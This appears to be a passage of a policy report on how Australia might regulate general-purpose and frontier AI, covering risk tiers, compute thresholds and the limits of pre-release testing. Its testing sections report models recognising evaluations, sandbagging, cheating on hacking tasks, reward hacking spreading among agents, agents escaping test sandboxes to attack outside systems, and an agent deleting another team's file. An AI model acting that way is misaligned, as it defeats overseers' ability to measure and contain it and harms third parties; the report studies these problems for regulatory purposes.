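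The bank also had its own work in mind, because it was unclear whether a machine-learning model that supplies one of many inputs to an economic forecast would count as high-risk. The flower problem looks fixable with better drafting. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers models that developers intend to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks", which would exclude a model built to sort flowers.

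The University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* answered "No" to Question 6. The university runs several chatbots built on general-purpose models, including one that answers questions about its policies and procedures. It thought this chatbot could be high-risk if students got it "out of the box", but not if only selected staff who understood its limits used it. It also asked whether the guardrails would cover every system built on a general-purpose model or only the models themselves. If they covered the systems, the chatbot would be high-risk by default, even if only those staff used it. The university answered neither yes nor no to Question 11, but recommended judging the context in which people use a model.

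The chatbot is a good example of why systems should not automatically inherit a risk rating. It is less useful for judging models, because the danger is a wrong answer about university policy, and choosing a careful audience reduces that danger. Restricting the chatbot to staff does not stop the same model from helping a hacker elsewhere. The university seems to have recognised part of this problem, as it suggested that a model's potential for unplanned behaviour should help decide whether it is high-risk.

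The consumer group CHOICE took the opposite view and recommended classing all general-purpose AI systems as high-risk. Although its co-director Edward Santow sat on the government's expert group on high-risk AI, the Human Technology Institute had not reached a final view on general-purpose AI and deferred to specialists such as the Gradient Institute.

Academics linked to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues, 2024) proposed in a submission that the government be able to update the list of high-risk general-purpose systems without a new Act each time. It could do this through disallowable instruments, which are binding rules that Parliament can strike down. The proposal implies that some general-purpose systems would not be on the list.

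The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based rules that were flexible enough for innovation. Taken at face value, a risk-based approach would not group all general-purpose models together.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each since published a blueprint for federal legislation in the United States, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's as being about how the country should govern its most capable AI systems. OpenAI published the blueprint on 2 June 2026, 16 days before its agent broke into the Medicare portal. The blueprint shows a leading developer accepting that the most capable systems need their own rules, although it was written for Congress and does not answer an Australian consultation.

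### A hospital and a novelist

Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to sort emergency patients by urgency, and a novelist uses the same model to write a thriller. If the model overlooks the signs of a heart attack in the hospital, a patient may die in the waiting room. The same mistake in the thriller might lead a doctor to write in and complain. The difference in risk comes from how the model is used. The hospital should test the system on patients like its own and train nurses to overrule it, and it may have to comply with medical device law, but these precautions make no sense for the novel.

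The fault is still in the model. If the model overlooks heart attacks mainly in women because its training data mostly described men's symptoms, it may do so in every hospital that uses it. A hospital can stop using the model or add a warning, but it usually can't fix the fault. The developer might also update the model overnight, leaving the hospital with test results only for the old version.

Fiction writing isn't always a safe use either. A novelist may ask how a character could break into a hospital's computers, and an attacker may pretend to be a novelist and ask the same thing. The company that runs the writing app can't tell from a single request which of them is asking. A law that classed fiction as low-risk because a model's mistakes do little harm there would overlook the risk of misuse.

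### Fable and Mythos: one model, two products

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Anthropic explained the mechanism in June, when it released the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also planned a third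 version for selected biologists that would remove the biology safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity.

On misuse, the arrangement supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor argued. The protection is outside the model, in the classifiers and the list of approved customers, and changing either one changes the risk. A law based only on the model would have to give Fable and Mythos the same rating, which would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

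But Anthropic decided everything that separates the two products. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on Fable did not design the classifiers and has no say in who gets Mythos. Safeguards outside the model can therefore still be under the developer's control, so an argument against rules for models does not by itself justify leaving developers unregulated.

The risk of malfunction, by contrast, lies mainly in the model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception, and expected Fable 5 to behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. One test can therefore inform the judgement about both products. The risk of theft also lies mainly in the model, because both products have the same weights to steal.

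The safeguards make the models less useful for some legitimate work, as critics of model rules would expect. They activated in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but Anthropic acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests, and at first it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. With the next version, Fable 5.1, the safeguards lowered the score on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, by 5.1 points, according to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. Those points were lost on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The loss could be much larger for a biologist without special access, which is a good reason for any legal duty to allow different safeguards for different users.

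### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies based on the characteristics of the company, rather than on its models or how they are used. Their sample wording would cover companies that spend more than US$1 billion in a year on developing general-purpose AI. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

In their analogy, a developer that can change its model or safeguards at any time is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous when the manufacturer makes a mistake. A bank can quickly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

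Some risks also have little to do with any single model. A developer might fail to protect an important training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also create a danger by letting a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons work with a weaker model that has that knowledge. A rule that applies to each model separately could miss all of these risks.

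Supervising the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so it is not obvious which change should trigger a new report to the government. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and report in between if it makes a decision that could greatly increase the risk. They also regard the computing power used in training as an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, a problem Caputo also raises.

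Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with this tactic, and it would be easy to spot among so few companies. The second, which is harder to answer, is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less, or to anyone who can download a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, although they think supervision of the largest developers would still be necessary. Their proposal also leaves out domain-specific systems, so some other law would have to cover a faulty résumé filter, for example.

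Australia moved in this direction in November 2026, when it announced duties for frontier AI companies. Laws on frontier developers in California and New York took effect in 2026, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). The Australian legislation will still have to define a frontier company, whether by spending, by the models a company has trained, or by some mixture. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixture a sensible intermediate step.

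### Dividing the duties

A law can also place duties at several levels by supervising the largest developers as companies, requiring tests of their models, and regulating particular uses whatever kind of AI is involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for this, since they want less emphasis on models and uses but would not drop either.

The Human Technology Institute's submission describes how testing might work under such a scheme. The developer would test the system for the general settings it is meant for, and issue performance guarantees with terms of use. A hospital, for example, could rely on those guarantees as long as it kept to the terms. If the hospital changed the system significantly or used it for something else, it would have to do its own tests. The developer would keep some responsibility for monitoring the system afterwards, as a carmaker does after selling a car, but the institute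 thought that dividing that responsibility needed more work.

The scheme suits a product with an intended use better than it suits a general-purpose model. A developer could write terms that exclude medical use, and a hospital would then have no guarantee to rely on, even if the developer knew that hospitals were using the model. Hackers would ignore the terms, so the developer would also need some duties that its terms could not exclude, including testing for dangerous abilities and passing on what it knows about likely misuse and common faults.

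The University of Sydney supported making deployers of high-risk systems equally responsible for compliance, arguing that deployers would then use their buying power to demand better products. That may work for a large bank or a federal department, but a single hospital has little buying power over OpenAI.

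## Should one set of guardrails cover every general-purpose model?

In the second half of Question 11, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked how it could adapt the guardrails to low-risk and high-risk general-purpose models. Some adaptation seems necessary, because one full set for every model would burden many small developers and still require too little of the few companies whose models could do serious damage. A short list of duties for everyone, with extra duties for the most capable models, would probably work better. But the law would then need a way to identify those models, and every available method misclassifies some.

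### Three models, one definition

The department's definition covers any model that can serve a variety of purposes, whatever its size, ability or number of users. It can include a small language model that anyone can download, an image generator and a frontier model.

The small model has 8 billion parameters and runs on a good laptop. It is a general-purpose model because it can translate menus, summarise emails and write mediocre poems, and programmers can build it into their own apps. If a student retrains it to write recipes, the result is probably still general-purpose, because someone else could retrain it for another job. The student may then have all the duties of a developer.

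The frontier model is clearly general-purpose. The image generator only makes pictures, but those pictures can be advertisements, textbook diagrams or fake nudes, and the department lists DALL-E and Sora, OpenAI's image and video generators, as general-purpose models. EU law is less clear on whether such generators qualify, according to Kumar and Manning (2025) in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

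All three would have faced the same ten guardrails, and there are far more models like the student's than like OpenAI's. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, passed one million of them in September 2024, the month the department published its paper. Many do a single narrow job, but even if only 1% were general-purpose, that would be 10,000 models. By comparison, Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that about 30 publicly available models in April 2025 had used more than 10^25 operations in training, the threshold for the EU's extra duties.

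Some people wanted one set of guardrails to cover every general-purpose model. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), from a Senate inquiry, recommended naming general-purpose models in a list of high-risk uses. The two routes into the guardrails fit together awkwardly here, because a model is not a use. An earlier Canadian draft law applied one set of duties to all general-purpose AI because it assumed that every such model is inherently high-risk. A single rule also leaves no boundary for companies to exploit, and nobody has to predict which model will turn out to be dangerous.

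The Privacy and Access Council of Canada joined the AI Now Institute in opposing any exemption for general-purpose AI. Their argument is a good reason to set some requirements for every model, but not necessarily the same ones.

The Australian Information Industry Association objected to treating all general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Its examples of low-risk uses were customer-service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications. The small models are the better example, because a customer-service chatbot may run on a frontier model.

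### "Overregulation, underregulation, or both"

The most pointed criticism of the single set came from Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that makes policy recommendations aimed at humanity's long-term future (*Horizon 2*, 2025). In *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of its submission, the charity argued that one set of guardrails for all models, systems, developers and deployers was likely to result in "overregulation, underregulation, or both". It still supported the broad direction of the proposal.

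One set of rules could easily be too strict for small developers and too loose for large ones. The student with the recipe model would have to consider every foreseeable use by her clients, although she has no clients, only strangers who download her work. She would also need a conformity assessment before publishing, and might well give up. Under the same rules, OpenAI would have to take "appropriate" cybersecurity measures and could assess its own compliance. A large company benefits from this loose wording, which is needed so that a student can comply.

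In 2023, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, had raised similar objections to an earlier discussion paper. It thought the government's risk-based approach did not target the particular risks of each application and ignored the new dangers from frontier models.

The department partly addressed this in guardrail 2 by asking only for measures in proportion to the risk, so a page of notes might have been enough for the student. But she and OpenAI would each have had to work out how little was enough. The Reserve Bank of Australia suggested a clear method for assessing risk, with examples of high, medium and low categories, which comes close to asking for tiers.

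### Where to draw the line

In Question 7, the department asked which indicators could define a general-purpose model as high-risk. It mentioned its own principles for high-risk uses, a computing power threshold of 10^25 or 10^26, and advice from a scientific panel or the government. The principles are a poor fit because they base a system's risk on its use, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The four main candidates for a threshold are training compute, measured capability, number of users and company size.

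Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. The department wrote "FLOPS", which normally means operations per second and measures a computer's speed. It also called compute a technical capability, although compute is an input to training rather than something the model can do.

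A line based on measured capability would depend on what a model can do in tests, such as how many software flaws it can find and exploit. This is closest to what the law is meant to address. But a model can be tested only once it exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try.

The number of users indicates how far a fault can spread. A technically unremarkable model with 100 million users could repeat the same falsehood across a country before an election. The EU considers user numbers alongside test results and a model's complexity. But the number of users is known only after release, and nobody can reliably count the users of a downloadable model. A model with few users can also be dangerous, since one user is enough to carry out a cyberattack.

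A threshold based on company size, such as the US$1 billion in yearly spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, would exempt the student. It could also exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply or retrains someone else's.

Compute and capability are therefore suitable criteria for guardrails against misuse and loss of control, while user numbers are suitable for guardrails against society-wide harm. None of the four criteria helps much with fake nudes, because a small company's image generator can produce them even if it uses modest computing power and has only a few hundred users.

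*A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia*, by a member of the public writing as simplythought, proposes a threshold based on capability, with compute or training cost as a very rough proxy. Developers below the threshold would face few restrictions, if any. Those above it might have to let outsiders test the model at several points during training and show that they had taken reasonable steps to align it, that is, to make it act as intended.

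### Working out a model's compute

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more.

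For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table adds a smaller and a larger model. All three sizes match open-weight models that Meta released in 2024.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the EU line (10^25) | Compared with California's line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
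| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6% |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 379% | 38% |

The largest of the three is well above the EU threshold but well below California's. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the EU threshold after about 24 trillion tokens. A developer who stopped training at 23 trillion would have almost the same model but avoid the extra duties that apply above the threshold.

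The formula suits ordinary language models but is harder to apply to some image generators. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the methods for counting operations are unclear for various types of system.

### What the number misses

Compute was always an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and several developments have made it worse.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. If a 405-billion-parameter model generates a million worked solutions to maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model can learn from them and gain some of the larger model's skill. Training the smaller model may still use less than a tenth of the EU's computing limit, unless the law also counts the larger model's computation.

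After the first long stage of training, developers train a model further, for example by having it attempt programming tasks and rewarding it for code that works. The simple formula leaves out this later training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, one of which sets a separate limit for these later stages, at a tenth of its limit for training as a whole.

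Compute used for reasoning at run time doesn't count as training compute. A model may solve a problem in an hour that it would get wrong in ten seconds, and a user can run 100 copies and keep the best answer, all with the same training compute.

Finally, developers can now build a better model with the same amount of compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* lists better data, better optimisation and new model designs as ways to do this. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure "effective compute", which adjusts for gains in efficiency, but it is harder to calculate and more open to dispute.

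DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek used it to build R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several maths and programming tests. A law that classified models only by compute would have put one of the best open models of its time in the lower tier.

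According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes also have no independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report, or to check that they have reported every training run.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the thresholds simple but imprecise, and says they are meant to select models in advance for closer attention, such as capability tests. Calculating training compute takes almost no effort, and a developer can do it before training starts because the plan already includes the number of parameters and tokens. No other indicator of a model's abilities is available so early, and an early warning matters if a model can cause harm during training, as OpenAI's did.

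Using compute only to decide which models must be tested is a good reply to the complaint that a compute threshold catches harmless models. If a large model is harmless, the tests will show that, and the developer will have lost some time and money. But if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to run the tests that would expose it. The rules therefore need another way to place models in the upper tier, such as letting the regulator add a model because of its test results.

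### Fixed lines and growing models

In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds* stated that no known model had passed 10^26 operations of training compute. By April, Kumar and Manning had cited two. They estimated that frontier training compute had grown four to five times a year over the past decade. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so a fixed threshold set at the frontier soon covers models well behind it.

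They also forecast how many models would be above each line by the end of 2028. They assumed that total computing power for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 (90% range: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). These forecasts are probably too low because the data cover only notable models, but some of the models counted may never be on sale in Europe or America.

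One response is to raise the compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a recommendation to move the EU's threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations and review it periodically. The AI Act allows updates but has no formula for making them automatically.

Another response is a relative threshold, under which the upper tier would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect that this would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, and a regulator could plan its staffing around that. However, a model that can help someone break into a hospital's network does not become safer because a competitor has trained a bigger one. A relative threshold makes most sense if defences improve as fast as the most capable models do, and nobody can promise that they will. Developers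 also couldn't be sure which tier their models would fall into, because that would depend on what their competitors did.

People who agree on using compute still disagree widely about where to set the threshold. Of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, one would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and two would prohibit it only above 10^27. The strictest proposal would make the 70-billion-parameter model in the table illegal, while under two others its training compute would be too low to trigger even licensing or monitoring. Much of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, so better measurement would not settle it.

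### What each tier would have to do

The department left the division of duties open. It asked whether general-purpose models might need only some of the guardrails, or different ones. The table gives one possible division for developers. It leaves out guardrail 7, on complaints, which places no duty on developers as such.

| Guardrail | Small model, far behind the frontier | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
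| 1. Accountability | Name a contact | Publish a safety framework |
| 2. Risk management | Write a short note on likely misuse | Assess serious risks in full and state what level of risk would stop a release |
| 3. Data and security | Use lawful data; no duty to protect weights that are already public | Protect the weights against a specified type of attacker |
| 4. Testing | Compare the model with others already available | Test for dangerous capabilities during training and before release |
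| 5. Human oversight | Drop; leave to deployers | Provide ways to interrupt the model, including inside the company |
| 6. Notices and labels | Drop for text; keep for realistic images, audio and video | Keep |
| 8. Information sharing | Publish a one-page description | Give deployers detailed test results and report incidents to the government |
| 9. Records and disclosure | Keep the facts behind the description | Disclose large training runs in advance |
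| 10. Conformity assessment | Drop | Allow independent assessment |

The student could probably comply with the middle column in a day, mainly because of the comparison in the fourth row. If her model can do nothing dangerous that people could not already do with a model they downloaded last year, publishing it adds little risk, and a few standard tests would give a rough indication of whether that is the case. The tests could miss a hidden speciality, for example if she had retrained the model on virology papers instead of recipes, so she should also have to write a note on likely misuse.

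Much of the right-hand column resembles the six duties that the government announced in November 2026, but the column adds a level of risk that would stop a release. Good Ancestors has also recommended a "Model Scorecard" for each frontier model, listing its capabilities, limitations and test results. The charity wants the scorecard to be mandatory because it considers voluntary disclosure unreliable.

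The image generator doesn't fit well in either column. It may be too small to count as a frontier model, and comparing it with existing models would not help much, since those can already make fake nudes. The important safeguards are keeping illegal images out of its training data, making it refuse to undress real people, and labeling its output. These duties should depend on what a model produces, whatever its size. A tier for frontier models would therefore need to be combined with rules for particular kinds of output.

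According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the Australian government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models but has not yet given a numerical threshold. This definition is too vague for a company that needs to know its duties before it starts a training run. A training-compute threshold could serve as the default, and the regulator could add or remove models after testing them. The threshold would be better placed in a regulation than in the Act. If it were in the Act and training compute kept growing at its past rate, Parliament would have to raise it tenfold about every 18 months to keep pace with the largest models.

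## Can the required tests find the dangers before release?

Tests before release can find many of the dangers in a general-purpose model, but they cannot show that none are left. Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical number of trials, and a list of test questions can't cover uses that nobody has thought of. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use. Guardrail 4 would still have required developers to test, which is useful because companies have changed their release plans after seeing test results. But it set no result that a model would have to achieve.

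### Four kinds of test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. The quickest check is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that is scored automatically. The developer might give the model 500 multiple-choice questions about network security and compare its score with that of last year's model. This costs little money and is easy to repeat. But a model can often use a shortcut to pick the right option without being able to do the work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such shortcuts inflate scores.

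Red-teaming is the adversarial testing that guardrail 4 would have required. Testers may find weaknesses that no question writer anticipated. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but finding nothing proves much less, since the team may have run out of time. A thorough search can be enormous. Gray Swan (2025), a security company, ran a month-long public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave in 44 specified ways. About one attempt in 29 succeeded.

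A novice trial measures how much a model helps people who know nothing about hacking. The developer gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, then compares how far each group gets. For misuse, this is probably the closest any test comes to measuring what a regulator wants to know. But these trials are slow and expensive, so the groups tend to be small (Anthropic's bacteriophage exercise had 16 participants) and can reveal only large differences. The developer also can't let participants attack a real hospital, so they work on a harmless substitute.

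Finally, the developer can give the model an agent task, such as breaking into a simulated hospital network and fetching a hidden file without help. Success is hard to dismiss because the model has completed the whole task. But the simulation may have no security staff watching for intruders, and the model may get the file in a way that has little to do with hacking.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

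Suppose the model passes every test. Let p be its chance of failing on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so pn ≈ 3, and

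p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

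These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a model with a real problem is also quite likely to pass. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 test runs will find no failures, and the model will then fail about 1,000 times a day after release.

The last row applies to the worst failures. Thirty million runs of an hour-long agent task would take about 3,400 years of computer time. The developer could spread the runs over many machines but would still have to pay for them, and a person or a program would have to check every run.

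The formula also treats failures as random, but an attacker keeps rewording a request until something works, and may then tell others. The failure rate in ordinary conversations is therefore a poor guide to misuse.

### A sample of what?

Even the 3/n rule holds only if the test cases are a random sample of cases from real use. The maker of a résumé filter can get close to this by testing the filter on last year's applications, which probably look much like next year's. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such sample for uses that don't exist yet. For example, three thousand error-free answers to questions about network security provide no upper bound on how often the model will give a nurse the wrong dose.

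Bengio and colleagues describe two cases in which benchmark scores did not reveal bad behaviour. In the first, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. The second case covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

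Users can also discover abilities that the developer's tests missed. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems. A GPT-3 model's score rose from 18% to 79% without any retraining. OpenAI had already released the model, and an ordinary test before release would have produced a score near 18%.

Tests of one agent at a time may also poorly predict how agents behave when companies run them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

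OpenAI has found a partial answer to the sampling problem. Its researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues accept in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most tests before release cover too little and are unrepresentative. They take conversations people had with an earlier model, remove the identifying details, cut each conversation off partway and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, looking for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

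If a developer replayed that many conversations with a model and found no failures, the upper limit under the 3/n rule would be about 23 failures a day at 10 million uses a day. So some developers can test a general-purpose model on realistic use. But people asked the old model only for things they thought it could do, so the replay may miss whatever is new about its successor. OpenAI also used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and someone planning an attack may well have opted out. A small developer with no earlier users has no conversations to replay.

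### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators caught Volkswagen selling diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut emissions until the test ended. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models were asked to classify 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than the same company's older models.

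Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show that models can recognise tests, but not whether they tend to act on that recognition. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models state that they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. Test awareness can also bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real.

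*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Guardrail 10 does not provide for this. An assessor could refuse the certificate, which might keep a harmless model off the market, or certify that the developer had carried out the tests, which would be true but not very helpful.

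There may be technical remedies. Researchers have made a model behave in a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity, but most outside assessors don't have the access this requires.

### Models that cheat

AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope, for example by looking up the solution online. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has found similar behaviour in its own agent tests.

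Cheating can raise test scores substantially. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Stern instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but assessors would still need to check transcripts for cheating.

This kind of cheating makes a model look like a better hacker than it is. In a safety test, that is less dangerous than underestimating the model, although it could delay a harmless product. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, causes the opposite error. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have observed it in experiments. A regulator would therefore need some reason to believe that a low score reflected the model's full ability.

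Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models AISI questioned did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI has people read the transcripts before it publishes results, but evaluators may not have time for this before a launch. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

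Testing can be dangerous. AISI once mistakenly set an impossible hacking task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, though it did no damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. Laws that require developers to test a model's hacking ability should therefore also require them to contain the model during the test.

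### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026 Gray Swan, the security company behind the 2025 contest, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal reports that in one scenario an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

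| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and do not predict rates in everyday work. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. Still, differences this large are unlikely to be noise, and they show that current methods can prevent much of the problem.

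Neither Gray Swan nor guardrail 4 set a pass mark. A developer could have met its duty to test by measuring a rate of 62.8% and recording it. The only requirement to respond to that result would have been guardrail 2's call for proportionate measures.

Testing is useful even without a pass mark. A developer whose tests revealed a danger can't easily tell a court later that nobody could have known about it. If developers share their results, a bank choosing a model for its customer-service assistant can use them to compare the candidates.

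A pass mark would also be hard to set. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% as well, but with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be above or below a 5% limit. A rule that allowed no failures would reward developers for testing less, since a model is much more likely to get through 100 runs without a failure than 100,000.

A better rule would require the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a stated limit. For a limit of 0.1%, that would take 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 if one failed. Extra testing would then help a careful developer instead of counting against it. The regulator would also have to keep the test questions secret, as Gray Swan does, or developers could train their models to pass.

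### What a certificate means for a glucose meter

Medical devices have undergone conformity assessments like the one in guardrail 10 for decades. The international standard for home blood glucose meters, ISO 15197, requires at least 95% of readings to be within 15% of a laboratory measurement, with a fixed allowance for low readings. Two competent laboratories testing the same meter should reach similar conclusions, because they agree on the meter's purpose, the correct reading and how much error to accept.

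An assessor of a general-purpose model has few agreed thresholds to test it against. Bengio and colleagues compare AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet measurable reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind about AI. The companies' own safety frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set capability thresholds and what they do when a model crosses one. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #79* in August that the White House had a framework for evaluating frontier models but had not published it, so an Australian assessor can't simply borrow it.

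Standards for these tests may come, but they take time to write and revise. ISO published its accuracy standard for blood glucose meters, ISO 15197, in 2003 and took ten years to tighten the main error limit from 20% to 15%. That pace was tolerable because glucose meters changed slowly. But a test of hacking ability that was demanding for AI models in early 2025 may be too easy for those of late 2026, so a standard that named the test would need constant revision.

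Mature standards don't always stop manufacturers from cheating either. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while it held a European certificate, and hid the material when inspectors came. A model that behaves well only during tests poses a similar problem. In both cases, the assessor needs some way to see what happens after the inspection.

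### Test results that changed a release

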